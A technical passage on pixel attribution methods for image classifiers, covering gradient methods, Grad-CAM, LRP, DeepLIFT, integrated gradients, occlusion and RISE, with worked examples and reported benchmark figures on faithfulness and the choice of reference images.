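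The original evidence for SmoothGrad was only visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, especially for objects on a uniform background.

Adding noise also does little to fix saturation. In the two-input example at (1, 1), with inputs ranging from 0 to 1 and σ at 0.2, the gradient is nonzero only when noise pushes the sum of the inputs from 2 to below 1, which happens in about one in 5,000 samples. With 50 samples, both scores almost always stay at zero.

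*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also produces pixel values that no real image can have. For example, a black pixel becomes darker than black in half the samples. The paper found that this adds further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and it proposes adapting the sampling to the permitted range. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends reporting σ and the number of samples, and checking that maps stay stable across hospitals, because fine detail may reflect the scanner or the stain instead of the tissue.

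Changing the network can also produce cleaner maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the gradients cleaner, and that SmoothGrad improved them further. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines training on adversarial images with smoothing of the network's activation maps. These approaches suit a network that is still in development, because retraining a network already in use changes it, and the new map does not describe the original.

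### Weighting the gradient by its history

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, reduces noise with information from the training images. AGOP stands for "average gradient outer product", a table of how the gradients of different inputs vary together across the training set. The method needs only its diagonal, which holds the mean squared gradient m_i of each input i. It multiplies the plain gradient by a weight based on that value:

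R_i = |∂S_c/∂x_i| × √(m_i / m_max)

Here m_max is the largest of the m values. An input that the network responded to strongly throughout training keeps its score, while an isolated high score at an input that rarely mattered shrinks.

Katakam tested this on artificial 8 by 8 images in which the pixels that determine the class are known, measuring the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the true ones as a share of the pixels in either set. When the shape to recognise was always in the same place and simply brighter than its surroundings, weighting raised the overlap from 0.201 to 0.314. When the shape moved and rotated, the overlap rose only from 0.225 to 0.233.

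The formula explains the difference. The weights are the same for every image, so they act as a fixed mask, which helps only if the evidence tends to appear in the same place. It may do so in aligned X-rays but rarely does in holiday photographs. Katakam also tested rendered scenes of geometric objects with ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, and reports an 18% gain over integrated gradients. But the weighted method's overlap was 0.129, slightly below the 0.130 for random scores. SmoothGrad had the highest overlap, at 0.179.

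### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM ends the backward pass at a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its units respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, while their positions still correspond to places in the picture. Suppose the layer produces activation maps A^1 to A^K, each a grid of Z cells. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the map's cells:

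α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative values with zero:

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

For example, suppose there are two 2 by 2 activation maps. The first has a 4 in the top left cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 0.5. The second has zeros in the top cells, a 2 in each bottom cell and a weight of −0.3. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −0.6 in both bottom cells. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so only the top left cell is nonzero in the result.

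Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and were worse at locating objects. With this step, however, a Grad-CAM map never shows evidence against a class.

*Saliency Maps* groups Grad-CAM with the plain gradient as methods that show whether changing a pixel would change the prediction. But Grad-CAM's scores are closer to contributions, because they multiply a gradient by an activation. In some networks, including ResNet-50, the last step averages each activation map and multiplies the average by a class weight w_k. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z in every cell, where Z is the number of cells in the map, and the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class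 activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks of this kind.

VGG-16 has more layers after its last convolutional layer, so the gradient can vary from cell to cell, and averaging loses that information. If a feature raises the score on the left of the picture and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero and it doesn't appear in the map. For networks like VGG-16, Bau seems right that the only basis for averaging is the observation that it works well in practice.

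Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are computed on a coarse grid. Several networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* end in a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each value covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. VGG-16 has a 14 by 14 grid, with blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid by blending neighbouring values, which turns the blocks into smooth blobs but adds no information. Each cell also draws on pixels outside its block, so the block's edges don't mark exactly where the evidence lies. Grad-CAM therefore scores regions, as LIME does, even though surveys list it among pixel methods. Its regions follow a fixed grid, unlike LIME's superpixels.

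The problem is severe for small pictures. On the rendered scenes, Katakam's network had only a 2 by 2 grid, and the highest Grad-CAM score fell on a relevant object in 0.2% of scenes, compared with 15.8% for random scores.

Guided Grad-CAM, from the original paper, sharpens the Grad-CAM map by enlarging it and multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map, which brings out details such as a tiger cat's stripes. All of the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, so the result also has that method's faults. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews other approaches, such as Poly-CAM, which combines early and late layers, and F-CAM, which trains an extra network to produce full-size maps. It also covers Finer-CAM, which keeps the coarse grid but explains the difference between the scores of similar classes. This change improved localisation on CUB, a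 collection of bird photographs in which many species look alike.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

A vision transformer does not end in convolutional activation maps, so users of Grad-CAM must choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates at several points in each layer, including the patch vectors before self-attention, the attention weights and the layer's output. The software drops the classification token and arranges the remaining values in patch order, for example as a 14 by 14 grid.

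In the standard vision transformer, the class scores depend only on the final state of the classification token. The gradient of a class score with respect to a patch's final state is therefore zero and can't be used to score patches. *Does Explainability Transfer?* instead uses the values that enter the last layer, where the patches can still influence the classification token. By then, self-attention has mixed information from the whole picture, so a high attribution at one patch doesn't mean that the evidence lies in that patch.

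Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or closely related methods to vision transformers. Most don't fully explain how they adapted the method, so two papers that report "Grad-CAM" maps may have computed different things. Using Grad-CAM on transformers is still common. For example, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) does so alongside the plain gradient, though it does name the type of layer it uses.

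### Cost and access

Like all gradient methods, these need access to the inside of the network. The number of passes for one map of one class is as follows:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | Gradient at the input |
| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | Backward pass with a changed ReLU rule |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 | 50 | Gradient at the input |
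| Katakam's weighted gradient | 1 | 1 | Gradient at the input, and gradients for the training images |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, partial | Activations and gradient at a late layer |

Katakam's method also needs a backward pass for every training image, but only once per network. The stored weights for a 224 by 224 colour image take up about 600 kilobytes. For any method that adds no noise, a map for a second class of the same image can reuse the forward pass and needs only another backward pass.

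Running times don't closely follow the number of passes. On ResNet-18, Katakam measured 11 milliseconds for the plain gradient, 16 for Grad-CAM and 104 for SmoothGrad with 50 samples. SmoothGrad took about nine times as long as the plain gradient, rather than 50 times, probably because a graphics processor can handle many copies of the image at once. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports a shorter time for SmoothGrad (21 milliseconds) than for the plain gradient (32). SmoothGrad repeats the plain gradient calculation, so this difference must come from the software or how the runs were timed. The number of passes is therefore a safer basis for comparing how much computation the methods need.

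## Scores that divide the prediction among the pixels

A gradient measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Several other methods measure each pixel's contribution by dividing the score, or its difference from the score of a reference image, among the pixels.

### Gradient times input

The simplest way to get a share is to multiply each input by its gradient:

R_i^c = x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i

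For a linear classifier, this is the weight times the pixel value, so the scores for the four-pixel dog picture are exactly the shares given earlier. For a deep network, the product is only an estimate. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. It assumes that the slope at the image stays the same as the input goes to zero.

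For many networks, a colour value of zero stands for an average colour rather than black, because the software first subtracts the average of the training images. A pixel of exactly that colour gets a score of zero, however strongly the network responds to it.

The scores need not add up to the output, because a neuron usually adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with one input and a bias of −10, so its output is max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99 the gradient and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. The difference is the bias of −10, which the map omits because it isn't a pixel.

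Saturation causes the opposite error. In the earlier example y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2), both shares are zero at (1, 1) although the output is 1.

In a ReLU network with no biases, the shares add up to the class score. Doubling every input doubles every activation and every class score, so the network behaves linearly along the line from zero to the image. Practical networks usually have biases, so the shares usually don't add up to the score.

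Multiplying by the input also tends to make maps look sharper, but Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues divide the class score one layer at a time, starting from the output. In their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the neuron for the chosen class starts with a relevance equal to its score, and the neurons for all other classes start with zero. The method then splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same from layer to layer:

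S_c(x) = ... = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = ... = sum of the pixel scores

Here j indexes the neurons of one layer and i those of the layer below. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) compare this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current out.

Conservation alone allows many different splits. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. If x_i is the output of neuron i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j, the contribution is z_ij = x_i w_ij. Adding up the contributions and the bias b_j gives z_j, the value that enters neuron j's non-linear step. The rule is

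R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Take a layer of two neurons, A and B, without biases. Both receive the inputs 2 and 1. The weights are 2 and −1 for A, and 1 and 2 for B. Suppose A has a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 8.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to divide | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Contribution of input 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | |
| Contribution of input 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | |
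| Sum of contributions | 3 | 4 | |
| Relevance passed to input 1 | 4/3 × 3 = 4 | 2/4 × 8 = 4 | 8 |
| Relevance passed to input 2 | −1/3 × 3 = −1 | 2/4 × 8 = 4 | 3 |

The inputs receive 8 and 3, which still add up to 11. Input 2 gets a negative share from A because it lowered A's value.

A bias breaks the conservation. If B had a bias of 1, its sum would be 5 and each input would get 2/5 of 8, or 3.2. The remaining 1.6 would go to the bias and be missing from the map, unless the user spread it over the inputs.

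The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 3 has contributions of 4 and −3.99. Their sum is 0.01, so the inputs get 1,200 and −1,197. The stabilised rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)) × R_j

The sign is 1 if z_j is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 11.88 and −11.85, which add up to only 0.03, so the stabiliser has absorbed almost all of the original 3. A smaller ε preserves more of the total but leaves larger scores.

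How much this matters depends on the non-linear step. When a ReLU's input is close to zero, its output is too, and the basic rule gives it little relevance. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero, so the rule can end up dividing a large relevance by a tiny sum. Ancona and colleagues found that the stabilised rule failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids.

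### Why LRP needs more than one rule

For a ReLU network, using the basic rule in every layer adds nothing to gradient times input. To see this, write each neuron's relevance as its output times some factor, R_j = x_j c_j. If a ReLU is on, its output x_j equals z_j, so the two cancel:

(x_i w_ij / z_j) × z_j c_j = x_i × w_ij c_j

Summing over j gives R_i = x_i × Σ_j w_ij c_j. The factors c_j therefore propagate backwards exactly as gradients do in backpropagation, and at the pixels they equal the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this equivalence for piecewise linear networks, if the denominators include the biases. A map made this way has all the gradient's noise, and its scores add up no better.

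LRP's own character comes from rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. Bach and colleagues give one that divides them separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α × z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β × z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) × R_j, with α + β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of the contributions and of their sums. For neuron A, setting α = 2 and β = −1 assigns its two inputs relevances of 6 and −3. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 assigns them 3 and 0, which leaves out the evidence against the neuron. All these splits conserve A's relevance of 3.

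A milder version, LRP-γ, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing. With γ = 1, A's contributions become 8 and −1, and its inputs get about 3.43 and −0.43. Samek and colleagues consider this rule suitable for the lower convolutional layers and the basic or stabilised rule for others. When they used the stabilised rule throughout a VGG-16 network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the maps were too complex and changed sign frequently. They recommend trying different settings.

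That advice carries a risk, because someone who tries several rules and keeps the map that looks most sensible is partly choosing the explanation they expected. Readers also learn little from the label "LRP" on a map unless it comes with the rule used for each layer.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image at every neuron. It runs the network on both and records how much each neuron's value differs. It then works backwards as backpropagation does, but at each non-linear step it replaces the slope with a ratio:

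(change in the step's output) / (change in the step's input)

Each input's share is the result for that input multiplied by x_i − x_i'. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. In the saturation example with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the changes is 0.5, and each input gets a share of 0.5. The rule also handles the ReLU with a bias of −10. With a reference of 0, an input of 10.01 gets a share of 0.01, which is the whole output.

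The cost is that the scores can depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

Both f and g output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). DeepLIFT assigns the two inputs shares of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Both pairs are complete, and the networks' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance, as do some forms of LRP.

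### Attention layers

The redistribution rules above assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. But the self-attention layers of a vision transformer multiply lists of numbers that represent patches by attention weights, and both depend on the image. Samek and colleagues mention an extension of LRP to attention units in machine translation, where the same difficulty arises.

One solution is to fix the attention weights at their values from the forward pass. The layer then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, to which the basic rule applies. But no relevance reaches the calculation that set the attention weights. If a dog's collar mattered only because it directed attention to the head, the collar would get no credit for that.

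The alternative is to divide the credit between the two factors of each product. Under a rule from Shrikumar and colleagues, each factor gets its change from a reference value times the average of the other factor's reference and current values. Suppose an attention weight rises from a reference value of 0.2 to 0.5 while a patch value rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.5. The attention weight gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the patch value gets 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, which add up to the full rise of 1.3.

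Software that applies the Rescale rule without special handling for products can give shares that don't add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x_1 − 1) × ReLU(x_2) as an example. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (2, 1), but DeepLIFT gives each input a share of 1, for a total of 2. Anyone who applies DeepLIFT or LRP to a vision transformer therefore needs to know how the software handles products.

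### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients need no special rules for any layer, because they use only ordinary gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the reference image x' to the image x, average the gradient along it, and multiply by the change in each input:

R_i^c = (x_i − x_i') × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c/∂x_i dα, with the gradient at x' + α(x − x')

The number α gives the position on the path, from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the original image. If the reference image is black, the point α = 0.3 is the original image at 30% of its brightness.

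Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the class score at position α, so that g(0) = S_c(x') and g(1) = S_c(x). Along the path, input i changes at the constant rate x_i − x_i'. The chain rule gives the rate at which the class score changes:

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i') × ∂S_c/∂x_i

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), the difference between the two class scores. On the right, the integral of the sum is the sum of the integrals, and each of those is one input's share. Therefore

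Σ_i R_i^c = S_c(x) − S_c(x')

The sudden changes of slope in a ReLU network do no harm, because the class score itself never jumps.

For the saturated unit at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input gets a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced steps:

R_i^c ≈ (x_i − x_i') × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂S_c/∂x_i, with the gradient at x' + (k/m)(x − x') and k = 1, ..., m

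Image experiments often use 20 to 50 steps. Alber uses 32, and Murphy and Shrestha use 50. In the saturation example, 20 steps give each input 0.45, because the gradient is 1 at only nine of the 20 points. The total is 0.9, which is 10% too low. With 50 steps, the total is 0.96. Measuring the gradient in the middle of each step would give each input exactly 0.5 with 20 steps, so accuracy depends on where the points are as well as how many there are.

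Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total with the difference in class scores and adding steps if the two differ. This check also catches programming errors. Alber's printed code leaves out the division by the number of steps, so its scores add up to roughly 32 times the correct total. The picture looks the same after rescaling, so the error is visible only in the sum.

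Each step of integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass. Samek and colleagues measured 5.8 maps per second on VGG-16 with 25 gradient evaluations per map, compared with 204 for LRP, which needs a single backward pass. DeepLIFT is also fast, and Ancona and colleagues found that its scores correlate highly with those of integrated gradients except in networks that multiply features together. DeepLIFT is therefore a reasonable substitute when a user needs thousands of maps from a convolutional network.

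### Why a straight path

The completeness proof does not depend on the path being straight. Any smooth path from the reference image to the image gives shares with the same total, but the individual shares may differ. Sundararajan and colleagues call methods that use such paths "path methods". They cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing for the claim that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the rule that inputs with no effect get zero.

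"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proves that the straight line from the baseline to the image is the only single path that always treats symmetric inputs equally. If a path brightens one of two interchangeable pixels before the other, their shares will differ for some function. This is a good reason to choose the straight line when nothing else is known about the inputs, but it isn't conclusive for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related and some intermediate images are more realistic than others.

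Averaging gradients along a path doesn't always reduce noise. Samek and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the image, so integrated gradients with a reference of zero equal gradient times input, regardless of the number of steps. They therefore averaged over several paths with random starting points near zero.

### Images that no camera took

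The images along the path may be unlike any in the network's training data. A black reference image produces images that could at least pass for underexposed photographs, while a reference of random noise produces mixtures of the photograph and noise. In either case, the gradients along the path reflect how the network responds to unusual images, and the integral gives them the same weight as gradients near the real image.

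Murphy and Shrestha demonstrate the effect with functions of two inputs. They move a small bump in a function's output around a circle while explaining the output at a fixed point far from the bump. The integrated gradients at that point change substantially when the bump crosses the straight path. On photographs, they find that most of the integrated gradients scores accumulate early on the path, where the image is still faint. The class score may already be close to its final value there, so that gradients near the finished photograph add little.

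Later methods change the path, the weighting or the reference image. Murphy and Shrestha compared several of them with their own Reveal-IG on ResNet-50, using 1,000 photographs:

| Method | Difference from integrated gradients | Positive-evidence score | Correlation with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | None | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Expected gradients | Averages over reference images drawn from training photographs | 0.086 | 0.014 |
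| Blur-IG | Moves from a blurred image to a sharp one | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Integrated decision gradients | Emphasises parts of the path where the class score changes quickly | 0.100 | 0.021 |
| Guided IG | Adapts the path to avoid steep gradients | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| Reveal-IG | Follows a path of probability distributions | 0.234 | 0.080 |

The positive-evidence score comes from the earlier removal and restoration test, using only positive scores. The correlation column shows how well the total score of a random group of pixels correlates, across many such groups, with the change in the class score when that group is removed. A perfect method would have a correlation of 1.

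Reveal-IG replaces each image on the path with a distribution of noisy images. Every colour value has a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. At the start, the mean is the average colour of the training images and the standard deviation matches the normal variation between photographs. Along the path, the mean gradually moves to the actual colour value and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, or about 15 of the 255 brightness levels for red.

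The quantity that Reveal-IG divides is the network's average class score over each distribution, G. It integrates the rate at which G changes as each mean moves and as each variance shrinks, then adds the two parts:

R_i = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂μ_i × dμ_i/dt + ∂G/∂ℓ_i × dℓ_i/dt) dt, with ℓ_i = log σ_i²

Here t is the position on the path. The software takes 50 steps and draws ten noisy images at each to estimate the averages. Each map takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients with 50 steps. The scores are complete by the same argument from the fundamental theorem, but they sum to the difference between two average scores, not to the class score of the clean photograph minus that of a single reference image.

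Reveal-IG's gains also held on a vision transformer, where it scored 0.495 for positive evidence and the next best method, Blur-IG, scored 0.269. In the two-input experiment, the distant bump still affected Reveal-IG, though less than it affected integrated gradients. Reveal-IG also assigned most of its scores late on the path, near the actual photograph.

The best correlation in the table, 0.08, is still very weak. The scores account for less than 1% of the variation in what happens when pixels disappear. Much of the advantage also seems to come from the noise that remains at the end. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced the final standard deviation to 1/256, the positive-evidence score fell to 0.124 and the correlation to 0.035, close to the results for Guided IG. The advantage may therefore come more from explaining a smoothed class score than from the new path.

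Reveal-IG also gives the network unrealistic images, because it adds noise to each colour value independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. But it removes the dependence on a single line of such images.

### What these methods share with SHAP

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all compare the model's output for an image with its output for a reference, and divide the difference into scores that add up to it. Some versions of SHAP build directly on the other two methods. DeepSHAP, for example, averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. LRP is less closely related, because it needs no reference image and divides the class score itself.

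Two methods can use the same reference and the same total but divide that total differently. For example, the function min(x_1, x_2), which returns the smaller of two inputs, rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients give all of this increase to x_1, because it is the smaller input all along the path. SHAP's Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. The researchers regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. The equal split seems better for showing that both inputs are necessary, while integrated gradients show which one limits the output.

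The methods also differ in the access they need. Integrated gradients and gradient times input need the network's gradients. DeepLIFT and LRP need the values inside its layers and a rule for each type of layer. According to Samek and colleagues, LRP also assumes that the network has a standard sequence of layers or can be converted to that form. Unlike these four methods, Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic.

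## Removing pixels and choosing what replaces them

The simplest way to make a pixel attribution map without access to the network's internals is to cover part of the image and measure how far the class score falls.

### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion scores a patch Q by comparing two runs of the network:

R_Q = f(x) − f(x without Q)

Here f is the class score or probability, and "x without Q" is the image with patch Q replaced. The patch's attribution is negative if f is higher without the patch.

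In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest activation map in a late layer responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class more, so a strong response inside the network doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it.

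Occlusion is model-agnostic and scores every pixel without gradients, whereas Gradient SHAP uses them, so the use of gradients does not distinguish pixel attribution from SHAP and LIME. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) classes occlusion, LIME and SHAP together as perturbation-based methods, which infer relevance from how the output changes when parts of the input change.

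Occlusion takes (L/w)² + 1 forward passes on a square image of side L, one for each non-overlapping square patch of side w and one for the original image.

| Image side | Patch side | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 32 | 50 |
| 224 | 16 | 197 |
| 224 | 8 | 785 |
| 224 | 1 | 50,177 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 65,537 |

Danese and colleagues kept the number of passes at 50 for every image size by making each patch's side a seventh of the image's. On an image 8,192 pixels wide, each patch is about 1,170 pixels wide, which is far too coarse to locate a small lesion.

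Patches can also overlap. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a 29 by 29 patch three pixels at a time, which takes 4,356 altered images and gives a 66 by 66 map. The map looks smoother than one made with patches that don't overlap, but each score still measures the effect of removing 841 pixels together.

Patch size affects the scores as well as the level of detail in the map. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) varied patch size on radar images of floods and found that smaller patches get smaller scores because they change less of the image. A large patch over a narrow river covers both water and land, so its score combines their effects, which can't be separated afterwards.

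### Evidence that appears twice

Methods that remove one part at a time, including occlusion, miss redundant evidence. If either of two patches, A and B, is enough to raise the class score from 0 to 1, removing just one leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of zero.

The opposite error occurs if the network needs both patches. Covering either one lowers the class score from 1 to 0, so each gets an attribution of 1, and the total is 2. Occlusion therefore doesn't satisfy completeness.

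Danese and colleagues tested redundancy on artificial scenes with two or four copies of the pattern that the classifiers had learned to detect. Occlusion and three other methods that remove regions each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. A larger patch could cover two copies at once if they were close together, but it would make the map coarser.

### Random masks

RISE, short for "randomized input sampling for explanation", hides many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are visible or hidden with equal probability. They enlarge it to slightly more than the size of the image, which gives the cells soft edges, and crop it at a random position. Multiplying the image by this mask fades the hidden areas towards zero. After N masks, the score of pixel i is

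R_i = 1 / (N × E[M_i]) × Σ_j f(x ⊙ M_j) × M_ji

where M_ji is the visibility of pixel i in mask j, from 0 to 1, E[M_i] is its average visibility, and ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. If masks were all-or-nothing, this would be the average prediction over the masks that leave the pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

Redundant patches do better under this rule. If either A or B is enough and each is visible half the time, both get a score of 1. An irrelevant patch gets 0.75, the average prediction over all masks. The map therefore ranks A and B first, but its scores are meaningful only relative to each other, since an irrelevant patch doesn't get zero. If there are four sufficient patches instead of two, an irrelevant patch gets 0.94, and sampling error can more easily hide the remaining gap of 0.06.

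Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, compared with 50 passes for coarse occlusion. Even with that many masks, some of their maps had noise in the background. One useful map shows why ResNet-50 found both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The evidence for "cow" was the one black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep.

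### The fill decides which pixels can score

All these methods need a replacement for the removed pixels. LIME has a default fill, SHAP uses background data, and integrated gradients uses a reference image. If the fill matches the original content, the picture doesn't change and the patch scores zero. Integrated gradients likewise gives zero to a pixel that matches the reference, because the factor x_i − x_i' is zero.

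A black reference image gives black pixels no score, even if a classifier recognises a panda by its black ears. Sarpong and Commey point out that many implementations use zero as the default, and that the resulting map doesn't separate a pixel's importance to the model from its difference from zero.

The fill can also change a score's sign. In the four-pixel dog classifier, occluding one pixel gives the same result as integrated gradients: the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and the reference. Three references give these shares:

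| Pixel | Value | Weight | Black (0) | Mid-grey (128) | White (255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 1.5 | 84 | −108 | −298.5 |
| Second | 231 | 1.3 | 300.3 | 133.9 | −31.2 |
| Third | 24 | 2.1 | 50.4 | −218.4 | −485.1 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 434.7 | −192.5 | −814.8 |

The third pixel counts towards "dog" when compared with black and against it when compared with grey. All three columns are correct and complete, but each is for a different comparison.

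Common fills for photographs each have a blind spot:

| Fill | Content that gets no score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black areas | Adds dark shapes with sharp edges |
| Grey, the average colour of the training images | Areas of that grey | Adds grey shapes with sharp edges |
| The patch's own mean colour | Any flat patch | Leaves the colour in place |
| Blur | The inside of flat areas | Leaves outlines and colours recognisable |
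| Low-pass, the mean colour of each small square | Flat squares | Leaves the coarse layout in place |
| Generated content | Anything the generator reproduces | Depends on a second model |

Replacing a patch with its mean colour fails when the patch is already a uniform colour. If the classifier uses a flat blue sky as evidence for "airliner", replacing a patch of the sky with its mean colour leaves the image unchanged, so the patch gets a score of zero.

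In medicine, the absence of a structure can itself be a diagnostic sign, so a blank patch isn't neutral. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) finds no clear criterion for a neutral value and proposes using a counterfactual as the reference. The attribution then shows which pixels separate the scan from a similar one with a different label. This seems more useful to a doctor than a comparison with a black image.

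### Images unlike the training data

Masking part of an image also adds new content, such as the edges of a grey square. The classifier's training images contained few such squares, so the class score may fall because the picture is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes scans in which masking unimportant regions pushes predictions towards "healthy" while the tumour remains visible. LIME and SHAP would count those regions as evidence of a tumour.

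Agarwal and Nguyen found similar effects in photographs. Covering part of a freight car with grey lowered the network's probability for that class from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out random background regions lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. They also collected 100,000 partly grey images that LIME produced from 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20.5% of them to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom.

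Whole reference images have the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* tested several common ones on a ResNet-50 network, which assigned some of them to a class with high probability, so those images are poor stand-ins for "no information". Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. A blurred background reduces this risk because it has no sharp edges. But they found blur too weak for small patches, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

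A vision transformer can do without replacement pixels because it accepts a list of patches of any length. Schinagl and colleagues cite a method, TIS, that drops patches from the list. But the network may never have been trained on incomplete lists, so it may not behave normally when given one.

### Generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen tried to make the altered pictures realistic by using an inpainter, a network that fills a gap with plausible content. They first tested how well different fills remove an object. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced the bird, and ran a classifier on the result.

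| Content in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur clearly removes too little. Even with the whole photograph blurred, the average probability of the original class was still 0.32. Noise may have the lowest figure in the table only because it confuses the classifier, so that figure doesn't make it the best fill. Some of the 8.9% could be legitimate, because the background can be evidence for a species.

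Generated content also reduced false alarms. When a 53 by 53 patch lay outside the object, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average with a grey patch and by 0.04 with generated content. Generated content also made LIME's maps more consistent from one random sample to the next. The gain in locating objects was smaller. The error fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for occlusion and from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME. Occlusion's error was still about as high as the error from drawing a box around the entire picture.

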